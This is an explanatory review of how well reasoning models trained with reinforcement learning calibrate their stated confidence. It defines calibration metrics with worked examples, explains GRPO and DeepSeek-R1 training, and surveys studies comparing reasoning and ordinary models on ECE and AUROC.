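# Calibration and Stated Confidence in Reasoning Models Trained with Reinforcement Learning

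## What calibration means and how reasoning models are trained

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. A weather service is well calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days for which it forecast an 80% chance of rain. The same test works for a large language model, because a user can ask it for both an answer and the probability that the answer is correct. If the model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence will be right.

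Nobody can check every answer, so a law firm might want to rely on the answers to which a model assigns 95% confidence and hand those at 55% to a lawyer. If the model assigns 95% to every answer, the number doesn't help the firm decide which ones to check, however capable the model is.

Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before the final answer. Developers usually train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts and a score for each attempt determines which behavior becomes more likely. This training has made models far better at mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about its effect on calibration. Some find that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately than ordinary models, and others find that the training makes models overconfident. Part of the disagreement arises because researchers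 use the same name for different measurements.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence, in this literature, is a number between 0 and 1 that serves as the probability that a given answer is correct. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, write perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the true answer and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. In words: among answers with confidence $p$, the share of correct ones is $p$. A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy and underconfident in the opposite case. Strictly, these are properties of a set of answers. A single wrong answer at 90% proves nothing, since a perfectly calibrated model produces one such answer in every ten at that level.

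Discrimination is the degree to which correct answers carry higher confidence than wrong ones, and it is separate from calibration. A model that gets 70% of an exam right and gives every answer 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the mistakes. A model can also be badly calibrated and still rank every correct answer above every wrong one, for example by giving 99% to its correct answers and 97% to its wrong ones.

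### Four measures and one example

If a model gives five answers with a confidence of 0.9 and gets three right, then gives five more with a confidence of 0.6 and gets two right, its accuracy is 0.5 and its average confidence is 0.75, so it is overconfident.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common measure. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for bin size:

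$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers and $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$. In the example, the answers at 0.9 have an accuracy of 0.6, a gap of 0.3. The answers at 0.6 have an accuracy of 0.4, a gap of 0.2. Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25.

Positive calibration error (PCE) is the same sum restricted to the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, use it to isolate overconfidence:

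$$\mathrm{PCE} = \sum_{m:\ \mathrm{conf}(B_m) > \mathrm{acc}(B_m)} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Both bins in the example are overconfident, so PCE is also 0.25.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $q_i$ and the outcome $a_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i - a_i)^2$$

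The three correct answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each and the two wrong ones 0.81 each. The two correct answers at 0.6 contribute 0.16 each and the three wrong ones 0.36 each. The total is 3.05, and dividing by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.305.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half:

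$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_{+}\,n_{-}}\sum_{i\ \text{correct}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}}\left(\mathbb{1}[q_i > q_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[q_i = q_j]\right)$$

where $n_{+}$ and $n_{-}$ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers. Five correct and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 9 of them, the two tie in 12, and the wrong answer is ahead in 4. AUROC is (9 + 6) / 25 = 0.60. A score of 0.5 is what random figures would earn.

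Changing the confidence figures while leaving the ten answers alone shows how the measures come apart.

| Confidence on the first five and last five answers | ECE | PCE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (the example) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.305 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 on all ten | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 on all ten | 0.40 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

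A system that always states the same confidence gets a perfect ECE if that confidence equals its accuracy. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) give the example of a system that answers yes-or-no questions at random and always states 50% confidence. A smaller problem is that errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Evaluators also draw the bins differently. Mei and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, put an equal number of predictions in each.

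A more serious problem for studies of training is that ECE can fall even when confidence hasn't changed. If a model always writes 95%, its ECE is 0.45 when half its answers are right and 0.05 when 90% are. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar case with GPT-4 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. GPT-4 gave 100% confidence for every answer and got 93.6% right, so its ECE was 0.064. Ma and colleagues report PCE partly because of this problem. But GPT-4's error here is all overconfidence, so its PCE would also be 0.064. PCE shows the direction of the error but still depends on accuracy, and it misses underconfidence entirely, as the last row of the table shows.

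AUROC depends only on the order of the figures, so the first two rows have the same AUROC even though one is badly overconfident and the other is perfectly calibrated.

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, so it is harder to game but also harder to interpret. A standard decomposition splits the example's 0.305 into three parts. Miscalibration adds 0.065, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Separating better answers from worse ones subtracts 0.01. The remaining 0.25 is accuracy times one minus accuracy, which doesn't depend on the stated confidence. A model that is almost always wrong can therefore get a low Brier score easily. Kadavath and colleagues saw this with programming problems, where small models' code almost never worked, so predicting failure every time was nearly enough for a low score.

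The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is lowest, and so best, when the stated probability equals the true one. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.24 and stating 0.9 gives 0.33. This property later made the score attractive as a training reward.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

Researchers obtain the number in three main ways, and the results need not agree even for one model and one question.

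Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states when asked, such as "85%" or "fairly likely". Eliciting it requires no access to the model's internals, and it refers to the claim, however the claim is worded. Mei and colleagues note that the leading closed reasoning models generally do not expose their token probabilities, which leaves outside researchers with few other measures of confidence to study.

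Token-based confidence comes from the probabilities the model gives to the tokens it writes, a token being a word or a piece of one. For a multiple-choice question, this can simply be the probability of the letter B. For a longer answer $y$ to a question $q$, one can multiply the probabilities of all its tokens:

$$\mathrm{Conf}(y) = \prod_{i=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_i \mid q, y_{<i})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model. The difficulty is that a true claim has many phrasings, and each may be improbable by itself. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" compete for probability although they answer the question identically. One way round this is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read off the probability of "True". Kadavath and colleagues call this P(True).

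After long reasoning, the chain of thought has usually settled the answer before the model writes it, so the answer's tokens are close to certain. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) averaged the probabilities of a reasoning model's answer tokens on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several passages. The averages were far too high, with an ECE of 0.36, but the small differences between them still helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUROC was 0.72, the highest of all the methods they compared.

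The third method is agreement among samples. The researcher puts the same question to the model $M$ times, with some randomness in the output, and counts how often the samples match the answer in question:

$$C_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}[\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}]$$

If four of five sampled answers agree, the confidence is 0.8. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, Xiong and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.548 from a single stated confidence and 0.927 from agreement among five samples. Sampling five answers takes five times the computation, and agreement can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

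### How a reasoning model is trained

Training starts with a base model, which a developer makes by training a network to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The training loss is the log loss, which is a proper scoring rule. The model lowers its loss by giving each possible next token the probability with which it occurs, which is a reason to expect its token probabilities to be calibrated.

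A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions, so developers use instruction tuning to train it to answer them. The developer first fine-tunes the model on examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning), and then often trains it on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses. The developer trains a second network, called a reward model, to predict their choices, and trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

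Reasoning training rewards a model for answers that pass an automatic check instead of answers that people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how an openly documented family of models was trained, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A function compares the final answer with the known solution, or runs the model's code against tests, and the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

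The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network of about the same size to estimate how much reward to expect, so that the algorithm can tell whether an attempt did better or worse than expected. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same question and compares each response's reward $r_i$ with the others, which gives the response's advantage:

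$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If 4 of 16 responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages for questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If 15 of 16 responses are correct, for example, the wrong one gets an advantage of −3.87.

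When the reward depends only on the outcome, every token in a response receives the same advantage. Training therefore makes everything in a successful solution more likely, including any expressions of doubt or unfounded certainty. The reward contains no term for confidence. Damani and colleagues note that a lucky guess receives the same reward as a well-founded answer, and that declining to answer receives the same reward as being wrong. A guess with a 30% chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.3, while "I don't know" receives 0.

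The best-documented example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to a base model, sampling 16 responses per question and rewarding them for being correct and for following a set format. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses also grew much longer and came to include checking and backtracking that nobody had written into the training data.

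R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so R1 went through more stages of training. The developers began by fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and then ran reinforcement learning. They followed this with another round of supervised fine-tuning, on roughly 800,000 samples according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), and a second round of reinforcement learning that added rewards for human preferences. DeepSeek also released smaller models made by distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning of one model on reasoning traces written by another. A model trained purely by distillation writes long chains of thought but has never been trained with rewards for its own answers.

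People call all of these reasoning models, which makes studies of their calibration harder to interpret. A comparison between R1 and an ordinary chat model mixes the effects of RLVR with those of fine-tuning, preference training and writing more before answering. A study of a distilled model provides little direct evidence about reinforcement learning. The cleanest evidence on RLVR comes from testing the same model before and after RLVR training.

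### Findings from before reasoning models

The idea of having a model state its confidence in words goes back to May 2022, when Lin, Hilton and Evans published *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, labeling each with GPT-3's actual success rate on problems of that type, so the model learned to state low confidence where it tended to fail. Some of this skill carried over to new material, but unevenly. On a different set of questions with several correct answers, the stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), against 0.374 for the model's own token probabilities. On multiplication and division, the token probabilities did better, scoring 0.104 against 0.155 for the stated confidence.

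Two months later, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic examined models of up to 52 billion parameters that had not gone through preference training. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and calibration improved with size, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made it considerably worse. Models trained with RLHF looked much less calibrated, but the researchers could largely correct this by raising the temperature, a setting that flattens the model's probabilities, to 2.5. Because the same temperature worked on several tests, RLHF seemed to have exaggerated the probabilities without scrambling their order. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

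OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the most cited result. On part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, GPT-4's ECE rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. That is a tenfold increase, though 0.074 is still low compared with most figures in this literature. The report measured confidence as the probability GPT-4 assigned to the letters A to D, so the result covers token-based confidence on multiple-choice questions, not the confidence GPT-4 would have stated in words.

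In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was often better calibrated than the model's own probabilities. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, ChatGPT's ECE was 0.068 for stated confidence and 0.140 for the model's own probabilities, and GPT-4's was 0.024 against 0.078. Claude 1, however, did worse with stated figures on science questions. Token probabilities were not available for many of these models, so Tian and colleagues estimated them from agreement among samples, drawing ten and finding how often the most common answer appeared.

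Xiong and colleagues, working at almost the same time, reached a much less favorable conclusion. The models' stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, which the researchers suspected was an imitation of how people talk. Averaged over eight datasets, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.627, and GPT-3's ECE was 0.52. The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest because they had different aims and used different questions. Tian and colleagues asked whether stated confidence was better than the alternative, mostly on factual questions that the models handled fairly well. Xiong and colleagues asked whether it was good enough to rely on, and included arithmetic and law. Even in Tian and colleagues' study, GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.35 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

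Later work has tried to identify which part of post-training worsens calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared the base model Mistral-7B with two models derived from it, one after supervised fine-tuning and one after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The base and supervised fine-tuned models, both trained with a proper loss, were better calibrated, while the DPO model was significantly miscalibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found the same pattern in the small model Qwen3-4B and also tested GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning cut calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034, while both DPO and GRPO made the model's confidence less reliable.

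## The case that reasoning improves stated confidence

A reasoning model states its confidence after a long chain of thought, while a model that answers immediately has to state its confidence in an answer it hasn't checked. If a check failed during the reasoning, or another answer was hard to rule out, the chain of thought contains that evidence and the model can lower its stated confidence.

*Read Your Own Mind* (2025) connects this idea to sampling. Agreement among samples is a good measure of confidence because the samples show what else the model might have answered. A long chain of thought can also explore several answers within a single response, and a model may need to do that before it can reliably state its uncertainty.

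The argument concerns what the model writes before its answer, regardless of how the model learned to write it, so it could apply equally to a distilled model. The argument could also be right even if RLVR damages calibration in some other way.

### Six reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

Much of the evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which compares six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families. All of them have about 32 billion parameters. R1-Distill-Qwen, QwQ and Skywork OR1-Preview are each compared with Qwen2.5-Instruct. The other pairs are GLM-Z1 and GLM-4, EXAONE-Deep and EXAONE-3.5-Instruct, and Qwen3 with its thinking mode on and off. Most of the researchers work at LG, which makes EXAONE.

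Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA contain factual questions. The other four are multiple-choice sets, made by splitting MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU) and SuperGPQA (which covers 285 graduate disciplines) into mathematical and non-mathematical parts. Each model was prompted to work out an answer, assess its own thinking, and then choose one of ten confidence classes, from "Almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0).

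The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset. The table gives results for seven of the models on one trivia dataset and one dataset of harder questions.

| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | MMLU-Pro non-math accuracy | MMLU-Pro non-math ECE | MMLU-Pro non-math AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 0.718 | 0.129 | 0.769 | 0.560 | 0.230 | 0.636 |
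| R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.646 | 0.039 | 0.654 |
| OR1-Preview (reasoning) | 0.738 | 0.052 | 0.795 | 0.668 | 0.030 | 0.679 |
| GLM-4 | 0.814 | 0.084 | 0.675 | 0.637 | 0.250 | 0.626 |
| GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 0.824 | 0.029 | 0.777 | 0.669 | 0.124 | 0.648 |
| EXAONE-3.5-Instruct | 0.715 | 0.130 | 0.749 | 0.498 | 0.285 | 0.590 |
| EXAONE-Deep (reasoning) | 0.687 | 0.104 | 0.763 | 0.580 | 0.191 | 0.648 |

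The trivia results are more persuasive because long reasoning does little to improve accuracy on trivia questions. EXAONE-Deep answered fewer TriviaQA questions correctly than its counterpart but was still better calibrated. On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1's accuracy was 7 points below GLM-4's, yet its ECE was lower (0.209 vs. 0.246) and its AUROC was higher (0.721 vs. 0.643). Higher accuracy therefore can't explain these improvements.

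The ordinary models hardly vary their confidence. Qwen2.5-Instruct put more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers in the top two confidence classes. R1-Distill used a wider range, and above 60% its confidence nearly matched its accuracy. But it too rarely went below 55%, which hurt its calibration on NonambigQA, where it got half the questions wrong and had an ECE of 0.195.

The figure of 33 out of 36 drops to 32 if ECE is counted for every dataset. The three exceptions already counted all involve AUROC, and the main results for the multiple-choice sets list only AUROC and the Brier score. The appendix shows that R1-Distill's ECE on the mathematical part of MMLU-Pro was slightly worse than Qwen2.5's, 0.105 against 0.094.

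A more serious problem is that the preprint's benchmark tables list identical figures for QwQ and Qwen3's thinking mode, to the third decimal, on all six datasets. Two different models would not produce this, so at least one set of figures is presumably a copying mistake. Without these two models, 24 comparisons remain, and the reasoning model did better on every measure in 20 of them. Qwen3 has separate figures from a follow-up test, in which the models chose a verbal class without seeing the probabilities attached to it. Its ECE on TriviaQA was 0.079 with thinking on and 0.169 with it off. Both modes use the same weights, so the difference must come from how the model answers.

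Yoon and colleagues attribute the exceptions to how ordinary models answer multiple-choice questions. An ordinary model tends to state 95% confidence if its result is among the options, and 85% if it isn't and the model has to choose the nearest one. They call the resulting advantage in AUROC unearned. That seems harsh, since a result that isn't among the options is evidence of a mistake.

The researchers also gave some reasoning models extra help. R1-Distill, OR1-Preview and GLM-Z1 rarely assessed their confidence even though the prompt asked them to, so the researchers inserted a sentence at the end of the reasoning ("Okay, now let's assess my overall thinking process") and had the model continue from there. This help probably doesn't explain the result, because the ordinary models' ECE changed little or got worse when they were given a separate turn to assess their confidence. GLM-4's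 ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.084 to 0.150.

The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. Over five resampled sets of TriviaQA questions, ECE averaged 0.051 for R1-Distill and 0.100 for Qwen2.5, a smaller gap than in the table. The gap nearly vanished when the models could write any probability instead of choosing a class.

### Tracing the gain to the chain of thought

Yoon and colleagues then looked for what in the reasoning was responsible. They illustrate their idea with a trivia question about which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. R1-Distill has the right answer, Cleisthenes, throughout. Its confidence rises when the chain of thought adds a fact that fits, falls when Pericles comes up as an alternative, and rises again once the model rules him out.

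To see whether this happens generally, the researchers cut each chain of thought at every 10% of its length, from nothing to the whole chain, and made the model answer and state its confidence at each cut. They used the two trivia datasets, where stopping early reduces accuracy only slightly, and fitted a straight line to each calibration measure. In the reasoning models, every measure improved steadily with more of the chain except Qwen3's ECE, which had no clear linear trend. In the ordinary models, most measures showed no significant trend and a few got worse. On NonambigQA, the ordinary models had their best Brier scores before doing any reasoning.

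The two GLM models make the most useful comparison. On TriviaQA, the slope for ECE as the reasoning went on was −0.016 in GLM-Z1 and −0.003 in GLM-4, and GLM-4's slope was not significantly different from zero. Accuracy rose almost as fast in GLM-4 (0.007) as in GLM-Z1 (0.009), so rising accuracy can't account for most of GLM-Z1's improvement in calibration. However, reasoning models don't normally have to answer partway through a chain of thought, so their early figures may be poor partly because the situation is unfamiliar.

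In the next experiment, the researchers removed parts of R1-Distill's reasoning and had the model answer again from what remained. In one version, they removed the inserted assessment of confidence. In two others, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite the reasoning. One rewrite deleted phrases such as "I think" and "maybe", and the other deleted every alternative and change of direction, leaving only the steps that led to the final answer.

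| R1-Distill's reasoning | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the assessment of confidence | 0.722 | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without expressions of uncertainty | 0.726 | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
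| No reasoning | 0.697 | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the alternatives hurt calibration the most. Accuracy stayed the same, but ECE on TriviaQA almost quadrupled, becoming slightly worse than with no reasoning at all. Reading a one-sided argument for an answer evidently makes the model more confident in it. The confidence assessment hardly mattered, which also addresses much of the concern about having forced it.

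However, the rewriting removed hedges as well as alternatives. In the published example, the original reasoning discusses at length whether the Order of the Elephant is Danish and includes several statements of uncertainty. The straightened version is a few sentences with no hedging. Deleting only the hedges raised ECE on TriviaQA by 0.067, compared with 0.119 for deleting the alternatives, so lost hedging could account for about half of the larger increase.

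Deleting the hedges also raised AUROC, from 0.782 to 0.837. The model then almost always stated either 95% or 65% confidence, and the answers at 95% were generally right while those at 65% were not. So the hedges seem to lower the model's confidence to a more realistic level without helping it tell right answers from wrong ones.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) supports this reading with 15,282 chains of thought from 15 models. Training models to think at length made them correct themselves, test hypotheses and admit uncertainty more often, but other behaviors were more closely tied to correct answers. Often, admitting uncertainty was either unrelated to correctness or negatively related to it. Honest hedging should produce a negative relation. Where there is no relation, the hedges lower confidence on right and wrong answers alike.

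In their last experiment, Yoon and colleagues showed three ordinary models three examples of R1-Distill's reasoning on other trivia questions and asked them to reason similarly. ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.135 to 0.091 for Qwen2.5, from 0.118 to 0.096 for EXAONE-3.5 and from 0.150 to 0.029 for GLM-4. The starting figures come from the version that asked for confidence in a separate turn, which raised GLM-4's ECE. Compared with the normal prompt, GLM-4's drop is smaller, from 0.084 to 0.029, but ECE still fell for all three models on both trivia datasets.

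On NonambigQA, GLM-4 with three examples had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.126, compared with 0.209 for GLM-Z1, the reasoning-trained model from the same family. This is good evidence that a model can get the calibration benefit without reasoning training.

In the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Yoon and colleagues describe this experiment as "fully isolating slow thinking as the source of the calibration gains". That claim is too strong, because the examples contained R1-Distill's hedging as well as its backtracking, and the researchers report no comparison with models given three examples of ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Length is a less likely explanation for the gains, since forcing the reasoning models to think longer did not reliably improve calibration.

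### Separating distillation from reinforcement learning

R1-Distill, the model in the most detailed of these experiments, learned to reason by distillation, so the results tell us little about RLVR.

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, tried to separate the two by comparing instruction-tuned models, distilled models and models trained to reason with reinforcement learning. Their 32-billion-parameter models were Qwen2.5-32B, R1-Distill-32B and Skywork-32B, which appears in Yoon and colleagues' study as OR1-Preview. Skywork's developers started from R1-Distill-32B and added reinforcement learning on mathematics, so comparing these two comes close to testing one model before and after RLVR. The comparison between Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill is less controlled, because DeepSeek distilled into the Qwen2.5 base model, not the instruction-tuned one.

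The models reasoned step by step and then stated a confidence between 0% and 100%. The researchers tested them on mathematics with the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025, and on logic with 150 puzzles from LiveBench. For science, they used the 198 graduate-level questions of GPQA-Diamond and 1,500 questions from SuperGPQA. They ran AIME and LiveBench five times.

| Benchmark | Measure | Qwen2.5-32B (ordinary) | R1-Distill-32B (distilled) | Skywork-32B (distilled, then RL) |
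|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Accuracy | 9.7% | 65.7% | 51.3% |
| | ECE | 0.752 | 0.240 | 0.183 |
| | AUROC | 0.695 | 0.813 | 0.928 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Accuracy | 39.4% | 62.6% | 63.6% |
| | ECE | 0.411 | 0.217 | 0.174 |
| | AUROC | 0.603 | 0.798 | 0.790 |
| SuperGPQA | Accuracy | 31.2% | 48.1% | 50.4% |
| | ECE | 0.446 | 0.352 | 0.298 |
| | AUROC | 0.644 | 0.659 | 0.665 |
| LiveBench | Accuracy | 42.7% | 73.3% | 84.7% |
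| | ECE | 0.472 | 0.152 | 0.074 |
| | AUROC | 0.556 | 0.777 | 0.876 |

Distillation brought most of the improvement. On AIME, Qwen2.5 solved fewer than one problem in ten, but its ECE implies an average stated confidence of about 85%. R1-Distill solved two-thirds of the problems, so the same confidence would have been much closer to its accuracy. Reinforcement learning then lowered ECE further on all four benchmarks.

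Skywork's accuracy on AIME was 14 percentage points lower than that of the model it started from, which is odd because reinforcement learning on mathematics should make a model better at competition problems. Zeng and colleagues say only that gains in accuracy depend on the task. The test has only 60 problems, so chance may explain part of the drop even with five runs, but the rest has no obvious cause.

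If the figure is right, it helps the case for reinforcement learning. Skywork's ECE fell, whereas it would probably have risen by about 0.14 if the model had kept R1-Distill's level of confidence while solving fewer problems. With an accuracy of 0.513 and an ECE of 0.183, Skywork's average stated confidence can't have been above 0.70, and its AUROC of 0.928 means that its low confidence scores were mostly on problems it got wrong.

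The science results are smaller but more reliable. On SuperGPQA, which has far more questions, accuracy rose by 2.3 points and ECE fell by 0.054. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy rose by one point and ECE fell by 0.043. Higher accuracy alone would not reduce ECE that much, so Skywork's stated confidence must also have become lower or better distributed across its answers. This improvement occurred outside the mathematics it was trained on.

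Yoon and colleagues tested the same two models, and their results mostly agree. ECE fell from R1-Distill to OR1-Preview on all four multiple-choice sets, for example from 0.245 to 0.186 on the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA. It rose slightly on both trivia sets, from 0.042 to 0.052 on TriviaQA and from 0.195 to 0.219 on NonambigQA.

The evidence from other models is weaker. DeepCoder-14B was trained from R1-Distill-14B by reinforcement learning on programming, and its ECE on SuperGPQA barely changed, from 0.386 to 0.378. On AIME, ECE fell from 0.342 to 0.222, but accuracy rose by 11 points, which is enough to account for nearly all of the improvement. DeepSeek-R1 was far better calibrated than the chat model DeepSeek-V3, with an ECE of 0.082 against 0.354 on GPQA-Diamond. But R1 was not trained from that chat model, and its training included much besides RLVR. The evidence that RLVR itself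 improves stated confidence therefore comes largely from Skywork.

Zeng and colleagues also report that, after distillation, models often scored worse on the area under the precision-recall curve for errors, which measures how well low confidence picks out wrong answers. On AIME, this fell from 0.959 for Qwen2.5-32B to 0.753 for R1-Distill-32B. But the measure depends on how often a model is wrong. Random confidence would score about 0.90 for Qwen2.5, which gets nine problems in ten wrong, and about 0.34 for R1-Distill. Relative to chance, R1-Distill therefore flags its errors much better than Qwen2.5 does, as its higher AUROC also indicates.

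The ranking of the three kinds of model mostly held under two other prompts, but on factual questions the smaller reasoning models were generally worse calibrated than ordinary models.

### Tests on commercial and newer models

Research on commercial models gives this view some further support, but it is less controlled. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared five models marketed as reasoning models with six chat models in a preregistered study. In its most interesting test, LifeEval, the model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses the age of death, and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the actual probability for comparison.

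This test largely rules out accuracy as an explanation for the difference in calibration. Because nobody can foresee when a particular person will die, even the best possible guesses would be right only 56.8% of the time. The reasoning models averaged 54.2% and the chat models 52.8%. Yet the reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037 and a correlation of 0.94 between stated and actual probability, compared with 0.150 and 0.48 for the chat models. The chat models' confidence changed too little with difficulty, so they became much more overconfident as the permitted margin shrank.

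One problem with this result is that the life tables are public, and some models seem to have memorized them. An automated check found strong signs of this in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from OpenAI's o3, but in almost none from the two Claude models in the reasoning group. The gap between the groups remained when the researchers kept only answers without any such signs (0.044 against 0.133), but this left fewer than 50 answers each from R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3.

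The other problem is how the models are grouped into reasoning and chat models. On a set of logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, R1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all got more than 95% right. The two Claude models got 42% and 45%, only a little better than most of the chat models, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was grouped with the chat models, got 96.5%. The most likely explanation is that the Claude models answered without extended thinking and Flash answered with it. If so, the reasoning models least affected by memorization weren't reasoning at length.

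On the other question sets that Michael and colleagues tested, the advantage was small or uneven. The two groups had almost the same average ECE on SciQ's easy science questions. There, o3 had the worst ECE because it got 98% right but stated an average confidence of only 83%. This underconfidence is much less dangerous than the more usual overconfidence, but it counts just as much toward ECE.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found only minor differences between instruction-tuned and reasoning models on short factual questions, including TriviaQA. It suggests that such questions involve too little reasoning for the type of model to matter. This conflicts with the clear gains Yoon and colleagues found on TriviaQA. The evidence is more consistent on harder material. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) tested models on tasks with several correct solutions, all of which the model should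 find. As the tasks became more complex, models that reasoned briefly found a smaller share of the solutions but remained just as confident, while models that reasoned at length lowered their confidence.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured the GPT-5 family at different reasoning effort settings. The Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121. Some of the improvement may reflect more correct answers. A recent model can still be very badly calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst Brier score in the study, 0.367, while the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103.

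Stated confidence may not be a direct estimate of being right, even where it is useful. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (June 2026) found that the stated confidence of reasoning models separated right answers from wrong ones better than token-based confidence did in four of seven cases. But stated confidence was more closely related to whether the model would later commit to its answer or decline to give one than to whether the answer was correct. A model can be committed to a wrong answer, and long reasoning might well strengthen that commitment.

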